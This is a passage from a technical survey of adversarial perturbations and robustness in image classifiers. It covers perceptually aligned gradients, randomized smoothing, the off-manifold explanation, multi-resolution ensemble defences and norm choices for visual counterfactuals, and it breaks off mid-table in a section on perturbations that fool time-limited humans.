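Here P is the projection matrix, Pδ is the harmless part, and the remainder is the effective part, which is perpendicular to Pδ and has the same effect on the network as δ. For example, if a layer only adds two pixel values, the perturbation (0.3, −0.1) splits into a harmless part (0.2, −0.2) and an effective part (0.1, 0.1). The effective part raises the sum by 0.2, as the full perturbation does, but has an L2 norm of 0.14 instead of 0.32.

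Chen and colleagues measured how much perturbing CIFAR-10 images changed the outputs of a ResNet-50. The smallest adversarial perturbations they tested changed the outputs by 6.2 on average (root-mean-square difference), while random noise of the same nominal size changed them by 0.12. Harmless perturbations 32 times as large changed them by less than 10^−14, which is rounding error. People can easily see perturbations that large, and Chen and colleagues suggest using harmless perturbations to make private photographs unrecognizable to people without changing how a network classifies them.

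An exact harmless subspace is guaranteed only if the layer has fewer outputs than inputs. The first layer of a standard ImageNet ResNet turns 150,528 values into about 800,000, so it may not have one. Chen and colleagues obtained one by making the first layer sample the image more coarsely. For layers without a harmless subspace, they found the direction that affects the output least. At the largest size they tested, a perturbation in that direction changed the network's outputs by about 0.01. Later layers can also discard information. For example, many networks set negative values to zero, so a change that keeps a negative value negative has no effect. Which changes do this depends on the image.

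The harmless part differs from the noise that Menn and colleagues averaged away. The network responds to the image only through Ax, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is always perpendicular to the first layer's harmless subspace. An L2 attack that starts from the original image and follows the gradient therefore adds no harmless part, unless it reaches the limits on pixel values. All the static in such a perturbation affects the first layer's output, whether or not people can make sense of it. An L∞ attack can add a harmless part because it uses only the gradient's signs.

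## Why perturbations of robust networks look like objects

A perturbation made for an ordinary network usually looks like static unless thousands are averaged together. With a robust network, a single perturbation can make a dog look like a cat to people if the radius is large. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared ordinary networks with networks adversarially trained under L2 or L∞. They first displayed the gradient of the loss as an image. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed the edges of the object.

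They then used projected gradient descent to raise the loss within a large radius. On ordinary networks, this produced noisy versions of the original photographs. On robust networks, it added features of another class, and the results often looked like examples of that class. The radii for these pictures were mostly far larger than those in training:

| Dataset | L∞: training | L∞: pictures | L2: training | L2: pictures |
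|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 32/255 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.25 | 1 | 40 |

On the animal photographs of Restricted ImageNet, the perturbations were 40 to 50 times larger than any the network was trained to withstand. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that changes of this size can alter an image's true class, which would make training against them impossible. The pictures therefore show the result of following a robust network's gradient far past the training radius, not what a perturbation at that radius looks like.

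### Many weak clues or one strong one

A simple model in the same paper may explain why the gradients differ. In it, an image has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 towards the label. One weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features.

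An attacker who moves every feature by 0.06 reverses all the weak ones, and a classifier that averages them is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes, so a classifier that uses it alone stays 95% accurate. Adversarial training therefore keeps the strong feature and loses some accuracy.

The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights. In the ordinary classifier, the gradient is spread thinly over 10,000 features, while in the robust one it is concentrated on a single feature. Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar in simple classifiers that told handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the digit, which the robust one ignored. The model does not explain why the strong features should be ones people recognize. Tsipras and colleagues argue that people are also insensitive to small pixel changes, so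 a network trained to ignore such changes should rely on features more like the ones people use.

### A classifier that draws

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the effect to generate pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They started from a blurry random image with roughly the colours and layout typical of a class, then took 60 gradient steps to raise a robust network's score for that class, within an L2 radius of 40 on ImageNet. Similar procedures filled in missing patches, sharpened small pictures and turned rough sketches into realistic-looking animals. The ImageNet network classified only 45% of images correctly.

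How well the robust network's pictures rate depends on the measure. The Inception Score is high when another classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes. On ImageNet, the robust network's pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. They did much worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the Inception Score may be high because the pictures are themselves adversarial examples, which tend to transfer to other classifiers and make them overconfident.

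In some demonstrations, they hardly limited the perturbation. To turn one animal into another, they allowed an L2 radius of 300, more than twice the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. The original picture then serves mainly as a starting point.

The pictures also show what a network associates with a class, which may not be the object itself. A network trained under L∞ to distinguish only horses from zebras seemed to associate horses with blue sky, so attempts to turn zebras into horses failed. The later paper *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* used a robust classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. In its examples, the images steered by the robust classifier looked better than those steered by an ordinary one.

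### Perceptually aligned gradients

A classifier has perceptually aligned gradients if its gradient with respect to the pixels shows features that people associate with the class. Researchers have used the term for two related effects: the gradient at a single image highlights the relevant parts of the object, and following the gradient for many steps produces a picture of the target class. A network could show the first effect without the second, because many steps lead to images far from the original.

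Researchers have mostly judged alignment by eye. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) wrote in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that no quantitative measure of it existed, and that there are countless equally good ways to make a picture look more like a given class. A single "correct" gradient is therefore hard to define.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed a measure based on the score, which is the gradient of an image's log-probability among images of its class. The score gives the change to each pixel that would make the image more typical. A diffusion model can estimate the score because it predicts a clean image D(x) from a noisy image x, and the score is (D(x) − x)/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. They displayed the classifier's gradient and the score as pictures and compared them using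 LPIPS, the learned distance described earlier. This makes alignment measurable, but it tests whether the gradient resembles another model's output, not whether people recognize anything in the gradient.

### Alignment without adversarial training

If only adversarial training produced aligned gradients, they might be a side effect of that procedure. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested another way of making networks robust, randomized smoothing. A smoothed network averages the outputs of an underlying network over many noisy copies of the image:

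f̂(x) = average of f(x + n), where each value of n is random with standard deviation σ

The averaging makes it possible to guarantee, with high confidence, that the answer stays the same within some L2 distance of the image. Kaur and colleagues used an ImageNet network with noise of σ = 0.5 and estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies. Within an L2 radius of 40, targeted perturbations produced recognizable features of the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network, while perturbations for an ordinary network again looked only like grain.

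At a noise level of σ = 1, the attack tended to produce one coherent object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of the object over the picture. This is probably because heavy noise hides fine detail, so only large shapes can change the average output. Even at σ = 0.5, the pictures often lacked overall coherence, and one generated solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes.

Averaging may not be enough by itself to make perturbations look like objects, because Kaur and colleagues also trained their network on noisy images. When Menn, Feng and Lee averaged with a single ordinary network, the results showed no objects, although their noise was weak.

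### Training for alignment directly

Ganz and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether a network with aligned gradients becomes robust. They trained networks on unaltered images only and added a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · (sum over all classes c of 1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g_c(x)))

Here f_c is the network's output for class c, and g_c(x) is a direction that should make the image look more like class c. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and g_c point the same way. It ignores their lengths, so the penalty does not simply make the gradients small, a method other researchers had already proposed for increasing robustness.

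There were three simple choices for g_c(x). Each pointed from the image x towards a picture of class c: one arbitrary training image, the average of all the class's images, or the image of the class nearest to x. The fourth choice used a diffusion model and Bayes' rule:

∇log p(c | x) = ∇log p(x | c) − ∇log p(x)

The right-hand side is the change that makes x more typical of class c, minus the change that makes it more typical of images in general. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one network design, using AutoAttack to test robustness.

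| Training | Unaltered | L2 0.5 | L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Towards the nearest image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Diffusion model's directions | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

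All four versions made the network much more robust but reduced its ordinary accuracy considerably. The diffusion version came close to L2 adversarial training without using any perturbed images. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, it scored 66.0% at L2 0.5, compared with 46.0% for L2 adversarial training. Increasing λ made the perturbations more recognizable and the network more robust.

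It is less clear that the meaning of the gradients caused the improvement. Aiming every "dog" gradient at the same arbitrary photograph of a dog is a crude form of alignment, yet it gave 46.6%. The penalty also makes gradients smoother and more consistent between images, which might help regardless of what they depict. Training gradients towards smooth but meaningless directions would help separate the two explanations.

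### The off-manifold explanation

Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both adversarial training and smoothing. They start from the idea that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. A small change along the surface turns one plausible image into another, for example by moving a dog's ear, while a change that leaves the surface adds something natural images don't contain, such as static. *MAGIC* (2022) credits Kim and colleagues with an earlier, similar conjecture that adversarial training keeps gradients close to the image manifold.

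Consider images of two pixels in which both pixels always have the same value. The manifold is the line of images (a, a). A classifier that computes 3x₁ + x₂ has the gradient (3, 1), which splits into two perpendicular parts:

(3, 1) = (2, 2) + (1, −1)

The part (2, 2) lies along the manifold, and (1, −1) points off it. The gradient's squared length is 10, and those of the two parts are 8 and 2, so the off-manifold part makes up 20% of the squared gradient. If we add weak random noise to an image, the average squared change in the output is proportional to 10. If we keep only the off-manifold part of the noise, the change is proportional to 2, or 20% as large. Srinivas and colleagues prove that these two fractions are always equal when the noise is weak enough. A network's gradient therefore lies along the manifold if the network barely responds to off-manifold noise, and vice versa.

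The Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier, knows the exact probability of each class for every image. Its gradient is a difference between two gradients of image probabilities, by the identity that Ganz and colleagues used. Srinivas and colleagues argue that both gradients lie along the manifold, so their difference does too. Anything unrelated to the class, such as a background equally common for cats and dogs, affects both terms equally and cancels out. The difference therefore involves only the parts of the image that distinguish the classes, which Srinivas and colleagues call the signal.

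Finally, robust training should push a real network in the same direction. In the two-pixel example, 3x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ both give 4a for every natural image. A penalty on the squared gradient is smaller for the second, whose gradient has a squared length of 8 instead of 10 and no off-manifold part. The penalty can therefore remove sensitivity off the manifold without changing the answers on natural images. Reducing the gradient further would also remove sensitivity along the manifold, which would change those answers and raise the ordinary loss.

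### Tests and assumptions

To test this on CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then trained classifiers with several robustness methods at many strengths. With little or no robustness training, the classifiers were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to noise along the manifold. As the strength increased, sensitivity off the manifold fell, while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. At high strengths, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

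The similarity between the gradient and the score rose up to an intermediate strength and then declined, so more robustness does not always mean better alignment. A network can become so insensitive that it ignores differences between real objects.

In another test, they added a letter "A" to MNIST digit images as a distraction. A robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. The difference was smaller for an ordinary network.

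The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Natural images lie on a smooth surface of low dimension, and the noise is weak enough for that surface to look flat.
- The Bayes-optimal classifier has a definite answer off the manifold, where no natural images exist. Srinivas and colleagues supply one by adding noise to the images.
- A fixed division of each image's pixels separates the signal from a background that is independent of the class. This often fails: blue sky is evidence for an airplane.
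- People recognize a gradient exactly when it lies along the signal. Srinivas and colleagues state this as a hypothesis.

They also have no proof that robust training works this way in deep networks, although the two-pixel reasoning does hold for weighted sums. Their alignment score is imperfect too, because it includes background that the Bayes-optimal gradient should leave out. The theory describes the gradient at a natural image, while the most striking pictures are made by taking dozens or hundreds of steps away from one. The theory can explain those pictures only if the network is also insensitive to off-manifold changes at the images along the way.

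### How varied are the images in a class?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. To sample the set for "cat", they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave "cat" a probability of at least 0.9. They repeated this many times and measured how many dimensions the results occupied, using the participation ratio:

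(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of d perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

| Set of images | CIFAR-10 size (3,072 values) | ImageNet size (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary network | about 3,060 | over 130,000 |
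| CLIP | about 2,650 | over 135,000 |

For CLIP, the set consisted of images that closely matched a caption. A caption of random letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", and all the samples looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and photographs "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They propose that this gap causes adversarial examples, because if the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, every image of a dog is close to some member of it.

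Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, down to about 250 dimensions for the best, and their sets were further from random noise. Squared L2 distances ranged from nearly 0 to about 600, compared with 512 between two random noise images. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

Recognizable samples appeared only in the lowest-dimensional sets. A network with 71.1% robust accuracy produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer, from sets with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43.2% robust accuracy had ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, and none of its samples were recognizable. So a network can resist many attacks at 8/255 and still classify near-noise as "horse" with high confidence.

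Part of this pattern may come from the sampling. For an ordinary network, a tiny change to random noise is enough to reach a probability of 0.9, so the samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. A robust network requires a larger change, which overwrites more of the noise and makes the samples more alike. The lower dimension and the greater distance would then partly have the same cause.

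A threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks than for ordinary ones. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs a probability of at least 0.95, but robust ones give them only 0.6 to 0.7, so the threshold excludes many real photographs from the robust networks' sets. The figures for photographs are not quite comparable, because people would also accept drawings and other images that the datasets leave out.

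### Recognizable perturbations of a fragile network

A network with recognizable perturbations but little robustness would show that perturbations can be recognizable without robustness. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a classifier that at first seemed to have both. It receives each image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Separate classifiers classify the image from the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores. CrossMax rescales the scores and uses the third-highest score for each class across the layers, so that an attack cannot succeed by fooling just one layer.

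Without adversarial training, the best versions reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Perturbations of up to 128/255 were easy to interpret. One added an edge down the middle of a pear, which turned it into two apples, and another turned a white cloud into the snow on a mountain. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a network whose perturbations typically make sense to people will also be robust.

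Another of their experiments weakens that proposal. They attacked seven existing ImageNet classifiers together and built the perturbation as a sum of patterns at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, with random shifts and noise at each step. The results looked like the target classes, although the classifiers had no special defence. An attack of this form can therefore produce a recognizable picture even when the networks are not robust.

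Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then tested the multi-resolution classifier with stronger attacks. The first version of their report put its robust accuracy near zero, but the code contained an error. Each round of the attack measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's result instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the perturbations could grow to 160/255 over 20 rounds. The corrected report gives these accuracies at 8/255, based on 100 test images per dataset:

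| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

AutoAttack had failed mainly because CrossMax and the random changes made the gradients a poor guide, a problem known as gradient masking.

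Zhang and colleagues conclude that recognizable perturbations are not reliable evidence of robustness. They point to ME-Net, an earlier defence that also had interpretable gradients but only modest robustness. Only some of the perturbations that defeated the multi-resolution classifier were recognizable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog. A classifier can have recognizable perturbations without being very robust because a large perturbation shows where the gradient leads over many steps, while robust accuracy depends on the worst image in a small ball.

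The classifier was still more robust than an ordinary network, which typically scores 0% in such tests. Zhang and colleagues tested the publicly released version, not the larger combinations or the adversarially trained ones that produced the highest original figures. Fort reported a preliminary result above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version. He also noted that a lecture audience had agreed with the classifier's "wrong" answers on two of the perturbed images.

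The networks that Ganz and colleagues trained for alignment use neither CrossMax nor random input changes, so their AutoAttack results are less likely to fail in the same way. Attacks designed against that training could still lower those results.

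## Which norm gives changes that people can follow

A perturbation made against a robust network can depict a recognizable object, but the norm also affects how easily a person can follow the change. A change might count as easy to follow if it alters only the object, if it adds features that people associate with the target class, such as spots when a cougar becomes a cheetah, or if different observers agree on what the picture now shows. A change can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. For example, it could fall entirely on a dog but be only a scatter of violet dots.

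### A comparison by 18 researchers

Boreiko and colleagues call their targeted perturbations visual counterfactuals, because they show what would make a classifier choose another class. They used a ResNet-50 that was adversarially trained on ImageNet with an L2 radius of 3, then fine-tuned for three epochs to also resist L1 and L∞ perturbations.

Eighteen machine-learning researchers, none of whom worked on counterfactuals, rated L1, L1.5 and L2 versions of 94 images. They marked which versions looked realistic, which introduced meaningful features of the target class, and which showed subtle but understandable changes. They could mark any number of versions, including none.

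| Norm | Radius | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 400 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| L1.5 | 50 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| L2 | 12 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

L1 did worst on all three questions. L1.5 and L2 scored about the same on meaningful features (p = 0.6), so the evidence for L1.5 comes from realism (p = 0.02) and subtlety (p = 0.00005). Differences this small could produce such low p-values only if the test treated more than 1,000 individual ratings as independent. Ratings of the same picture or by the same person tend to be similar, so the result for realism is less certain than its p-value suggests.

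The percentages also don't show how much the participants agreed with each other. A score of 63% could mean that everyone accepted the same 63% of the pictures, or that participants disagreed about every picture. Participants also didn't have to name what a picture showed or predict the change before seeing it.

### Coloured dots and altered backgrounds

Boreiko and colleagues measured where the changes fell in 2,048 ImageNet photographs with the object's pixels marked. Under L2, only 57% of the total change fell on the object, and the average distance between the change and the object was about 14 pixels.

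In one example, the attack altered a photograph of a Samoyed to raise the network's probability for "Pomeranian". Under L1, the change was almost entirely on the dog, at an average distance of 0.04 pixels from it. The average distance was 2.9 pixels under L1.5 and 78 under L2, where the attack altered most of the background. The probability for "Pomeranian" reached only 0.33 under L1, compared with 0.94 under L1.5 and 0.99 under L2.

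They also took the smallest set of pixels that accounted for 95% of each change and compared it with the object's area. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 0.05 under L1, 0.38 under L1.5 and 0.35 under L2. L1 scored low because its changes covered little of the object.

The background changes follow from how much of the allowed perturbation a faint change uses under each norm. Suppose an attack changes 10,000 background values by 0.02 each. An L_p radius limits the sum of |δ|^p, and this change would use 50% of the limit at the L1 radius of 400, but only 8% at the L1.5 radius of 50 and 3% at the L2 radius of 12. An L2 attack can therefore alter the background using little of its limit, even if the gain is small.

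L1 attacks produce odd colours for a similar reason. They tend to push a few values all the way to 0 or 1, and a pixel's red, green and blue are separate values. Raising only the blue value of a brown pixel (0.5, 0.35, 0.2) to 1 turns it bright violet.

### Are the three radii comparable?

Boreiko and colleagues chose the radii so that the network was usually confident in the target class and the changes were visible. Their L1.5 perturbations had an average L2 length of 11.0, close to the radius of 12 they used for L2 perturbations. They don't report an average L2 length for L1 perturbations. An L1 perturbation with a radius of 400, made up of changes of 0.5 each, would alter 800 values, about 0.5% of the image, and have an L2 length of about 14.

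Perturbations of equal length can differ in visibility, as Sen and colleagues found, and in their effect on the network. The Samoyed example suggests that some L1 perturbations stopped well short of the target class. This, rather than their scattered pattern, may explain part of L1's low score for meaningful features. Choosing each radius to reach the same target probability would be a fairer test.

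No single radius suits every picture, and Boreiko and colleagues recommend letting viewers vary it. A soccer ball did not turn into a tennis ball even at an L1.5 radius of 100, because turning black and white pixels yellow takes a large change. One of the worst-rated changes in the study, from a paddle to a bearskin hat, failed under all three norms.

Perturbations can also make clear changes that nobody would expect. Those towards "Granny Smith", a kind of apple, repeatedly added marks that looked like text. Boreiko and colleagues traced this to the training data, where 90 of the 1,300 pictures of the class had a watermark, 53 of them from the same photo agency. When they added that agency's watermark to test photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 wrongly answered "Granny Smith" more often, and the share of its "Granny Smith" answers that were correct fell from 90% to 53%. Perturbations towards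 "white shark" often drew the bars of a diver's cage. Such features were visible under L1.5 and L2, while the L1 pictures mostly showed artefacts.

### The norm used in training

The norm that limits a perturbation can differ from the one used to train the network. Boreiko and colleagues varied both and compared the results by Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better. The table averages the scores for perturbed photographs from the ImageNet test set and two more unusual collections.

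| Training of the ImageNet network | L1.5 perturbations | L2 perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.8 | 40.1 |
| L∞, radius 4/255 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| L2, radius 3 | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| L∞, then fine-tuned on L1 and L∞ | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| L2, then fine-tuned on L1 and L∞ | 14.8 | 15.5 |

L1.5 perturbations scored better than L2 ones on the two fine-tuned networks, but slightly worse on the network trained only under L2. The 18 researchers saw pictures only from the network in the last row, so their preference for L1.5 may depend partly on the fine-tuning.

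The difference between L∞ and L2 training was much larger, but one epoch of fine-tuning removed most of it. L∞ training also gave the worst scores on CIFAR-10, at 44.0 for L1.5 perturbations, compared with 30 to 32 for networks trained under L1 or L2. Boreiko and colleagues thought the pictures from CIFAR-10 networks trained with L2 radii of 0.25 to 0.75 looked similar. A radius of 0.1 seemed too small, and a radius of 1 brought back some artefacts.

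### Does robustness carry over between norms?

A likely reason for the poor scores is that robustness under L∞ often doesn't protect a network under other norms. The L∞-trained ImageNet network classified 62.4% of unaltered images correctly, but only 18.3% under L2 attacks of radius 2 and 2.8% under L1.5 attacks of radius 12.5. The L2-trained network scored 57.9%, 45.7% and 37.4% on the same three tests. Under L1.5, the L∞-trained network was almost as fragile as an ordinary one, so an attack could fool it with changes that don't depict anything.

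The model of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, shows how this can happen. Reversing every weak feature takes a change of 0.06 to each, which has an L∞ norm of 0.06 but an L1 norm of 600. Reversing the strong feature takes a change of 2 under either norm. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists small L∞ changes but not an L1 change of 2, while one that averages the weak features resists that L1 change but not an L∞ change of 0.06. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* proves that every classifier in this model has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

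Real networks are less extreme. The same 2019 work reports these accuracies on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of 2,000/255, or about 7.8:

| Training | Under L∞ attack | Under L1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% |
| The stronger of the two attacks on each image | 65.7% | 62.5% |

Here L1 training carried over to L∞ far better than the reverse, but on MNIST the L1-trained network scored 0% under L∞ attacks of radius 0.3. The L∞-trained MNIST network scored 91.1% under those attacks but only about 12% under L1 and L2 attacks. It had learned to ignore faint grey values, which defeats attacks that can lighten a black pixel by only 0.3, but L1 and L2 attacks can lighten a few pixels by much more.

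*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, also from 2019, compared L2 and L∞ training on 100 ImageNet classes. Each score is a network's total accuracy over six attack sizes, as a percentage of the best that adversarial training against that attack achieved.

| Training | Score under L∞ | Score under L2 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, radius 4/255 | 72.1 | 73.6 |
| L∞, radius 32/255 | 88.1 | 41.9 |
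| L2, radius 600/255 (about 2.4) | 61.9 | 71.6 |
| L2, radius 4,800/255 (about 19) | 80.4 | 87.7 |

L∞ training carried over well at a small radius and poorly at a large one, while L2 training carried over well at both. The result at 4/255 looks much better than the 18.3% that Boreiko and colleagues measured for a network trained at the same radius. However, these attacks were targeted, which makes them harder, and there were only 100 classes.

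Shirian and colleagues' capped attacks suggest that L1 attacks on L∞-trained networks also need large changes to a few values. These changes probably look like isolated dots, which the 18 researchers rated poorly.

### Human and network observers

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, viewed L∞ training more favourably, but they based this on a different kind of picture. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts from a reference picture, such as a photograph of a cup. It searches for another picture that activates the network's "cup" output about as strongly but differs as much as possible from the reference at a chosen stage of processing. "Stretching" the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, while stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed the pose or the number of objects.

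An image generator produces these pictures, and a search adjusts the generator's 4,096 inputs. The pictures are not perturbations within a norm ball. When the search stretched the pixels, the average L2 distance from the reference was about 282, twice the distance between two photographs of the same class.

Twenty-five people saw each picture for a twentieth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 12 classes. The pictures came from an ordinary ResNet-50 and from one trained under L2 with a radius of 3. People recognized the L2-trained network's pictures more often overall, but their recognition of those pictures fell as the stretched layer got deeper. The ordinary network's pictures were easiest to recognize when the stretched layer was deep, so the gap between the two networks narrowed with depth.

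Tausani and colleagues also gave the pictures to other networks, with these average accuracies:

| Pictures from | Stage stretched | Ordinary observer networks | L2-trained observer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Pixels | 40% | 22% |
| | Middle layer | 48% | 26% |
| | Deep layer | 78% | 64% |
| L2-trained network | Pixels | 84% | 94% |
| | Middle layer | 72% | 86% |
| | Deep layer | 72% | 89% |

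The observer networks followed the human pattern only roughly. For the L2-trained network's pictures, their accuracy fell from the pixels to the middle layer but did not fall further.

Only networks, not people, judged the pictures from an L∞-trained ResNet-50. Observer networks that were also L∞-trained stayed near their maximum accuracy or became more accurate with depth. Tausani and colleagues conclude that L∞ training leads to more interpretable pictures overall than L2 training. But these observers had the same kind of training as the network that produced the pictures, and may have relied on features that people don't notice. Ordinary networks recognized the same pictures less well. It remains to be tested whether people would find them easier to recognize than pictures from an L2-trained network.

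The decline with depth also applies to pictures far from the reference. Tausani and colleagues compared their stretched pictures with metamers, which match the reference as closely as possible at a chosen layer. Observer networks classified the L2-trained network's deep-layer metamers correctly 99% of the time. The average distance at that layer was 8 between the metamers and the reference, 406 between the stretched pictures and the reference, and 239 between two photographs of the same class.

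### Following a path instead of a pixel norm

Another approach measures the change with a perceptual distance instead of a pixel norm. Using such a distance only in training may not be enough to give changes that people can follow. Boreiko and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained this way, and its L2 perturbations showed strong artefacts.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use a robust network's measure of distance to make the change. The change follows a geodesic, which is the shortest path between two points under a given measure of distance. The path is a sequence of pictures from an image generator, and the robust network is used to measure each step. The classifier whose answer they want to change doesn't have to be robust.

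The search minimizes the path's energy, which, apart from a constant factor, is

the sum over steps i and layers k of w_k · ‖h_k(x_(i+1)) − h_k(x_i)‖₂².

Here x_i is the i-th picture, h_k(x_i) is the robust network's activations at layer k, and w_k adjusts for the size of the layer. Squaring the steps discourages sudden jumps. Covering a distance of 10 in two steps of 5 gives a total of 25 + 25 = 50, while steps of 9 and 1 give 81 + 1 = 82.

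To turn a cat into a dog, the method works in two phases:

1. It starts with a path from the cat to an arbitrary picture of a dog, keeps both ends fixed, and adjusts the pictures in between to lower the energy.
2. It releases the dog end and adds a loss for any answer other than "dog". At intervals, it cuts the path back to the picture closest to the cat that the classifier still calls a dog.

The result is a dog that otherwise resembles the original cat. The starting dog had little influence on the result. Across 15 starting pictures per cat, the resulting dogs differed from one another 21% as much as random dog pictures did, measured by LPIPS.

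Zaher and colleagues compared their method with four others that search the same generator. On animal faces, their method had the best Fréchet Inception Distance, 8.3 against 12.7 for the next best. The gap widened to 9.1 against 28.3 when a robust network computed the score. A method that penalized pixel distance made smaller changes in L2 distance (0.73 against 1.14), but its changes were almost nine times as large as theirs when measured with a robust network. In the examples, the pixel-distance method changed the classifier's output without convincingly changing the animal.

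Some of this advantage may come from starting with a real example of the target class, while the other methods start with the original picture. A separate test kept both ends of the path fixed and varied only the measure of distance. Measuring distance with the robust network's features gave the smoothest sequences, while using an ordinary network's features left fading and abrupt changes between classes. This comparison relies on examples judged by eye.

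Zaher and colleagues collected no data from people. They scored the results with a different robust network from the one that shaped the path, but both networks were adversarially trained and may share the same weaknesses. A short path may also not look like a small change to a person, since LPIPS predicted visibility less well when it used robust networks.

The method also needs a generator for each kind of picture, and Zaher and colleagues used it only on animal faces, human faces and plant leaves. Training a generator took about 140 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and each 512 by 512 result then took 3.4 minutes.

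## Small perturbations that change what people see

A perturbation made against one network often causes errors in another, so it might also affect people. Because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels, researchers make perturbations using networks and then test them on volunteers.

### Cats and dogs in 63 milliseconds

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people with perturbations made against ten ImageNet networks at once. Perturbations that fool many networks are more likely to fool one they were not made for. The researchers also blurred some of the networks' input towards the edges to imitate the eye. The perturbations had an L∞ norm of 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet radius. People could see the change, but with enough time they generally still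 recognized the original object.

Each session used two classes, such as cats and dogs. A picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten noise patterns that interrupted further processing, and the participant pressed one of two buttons. With so little time, people made mistakes even on unaltered photographs, which made it possible to detect small effects.

As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the object. On two networks not used to make the perturbations, the upright versions succeeded 57% to 89% of the time and the flipped ones at most 1.5%. The table shows how many people did worse with the upright perturbation.

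| Classes | People tested | Worse than on unaltered pictures | Worse than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
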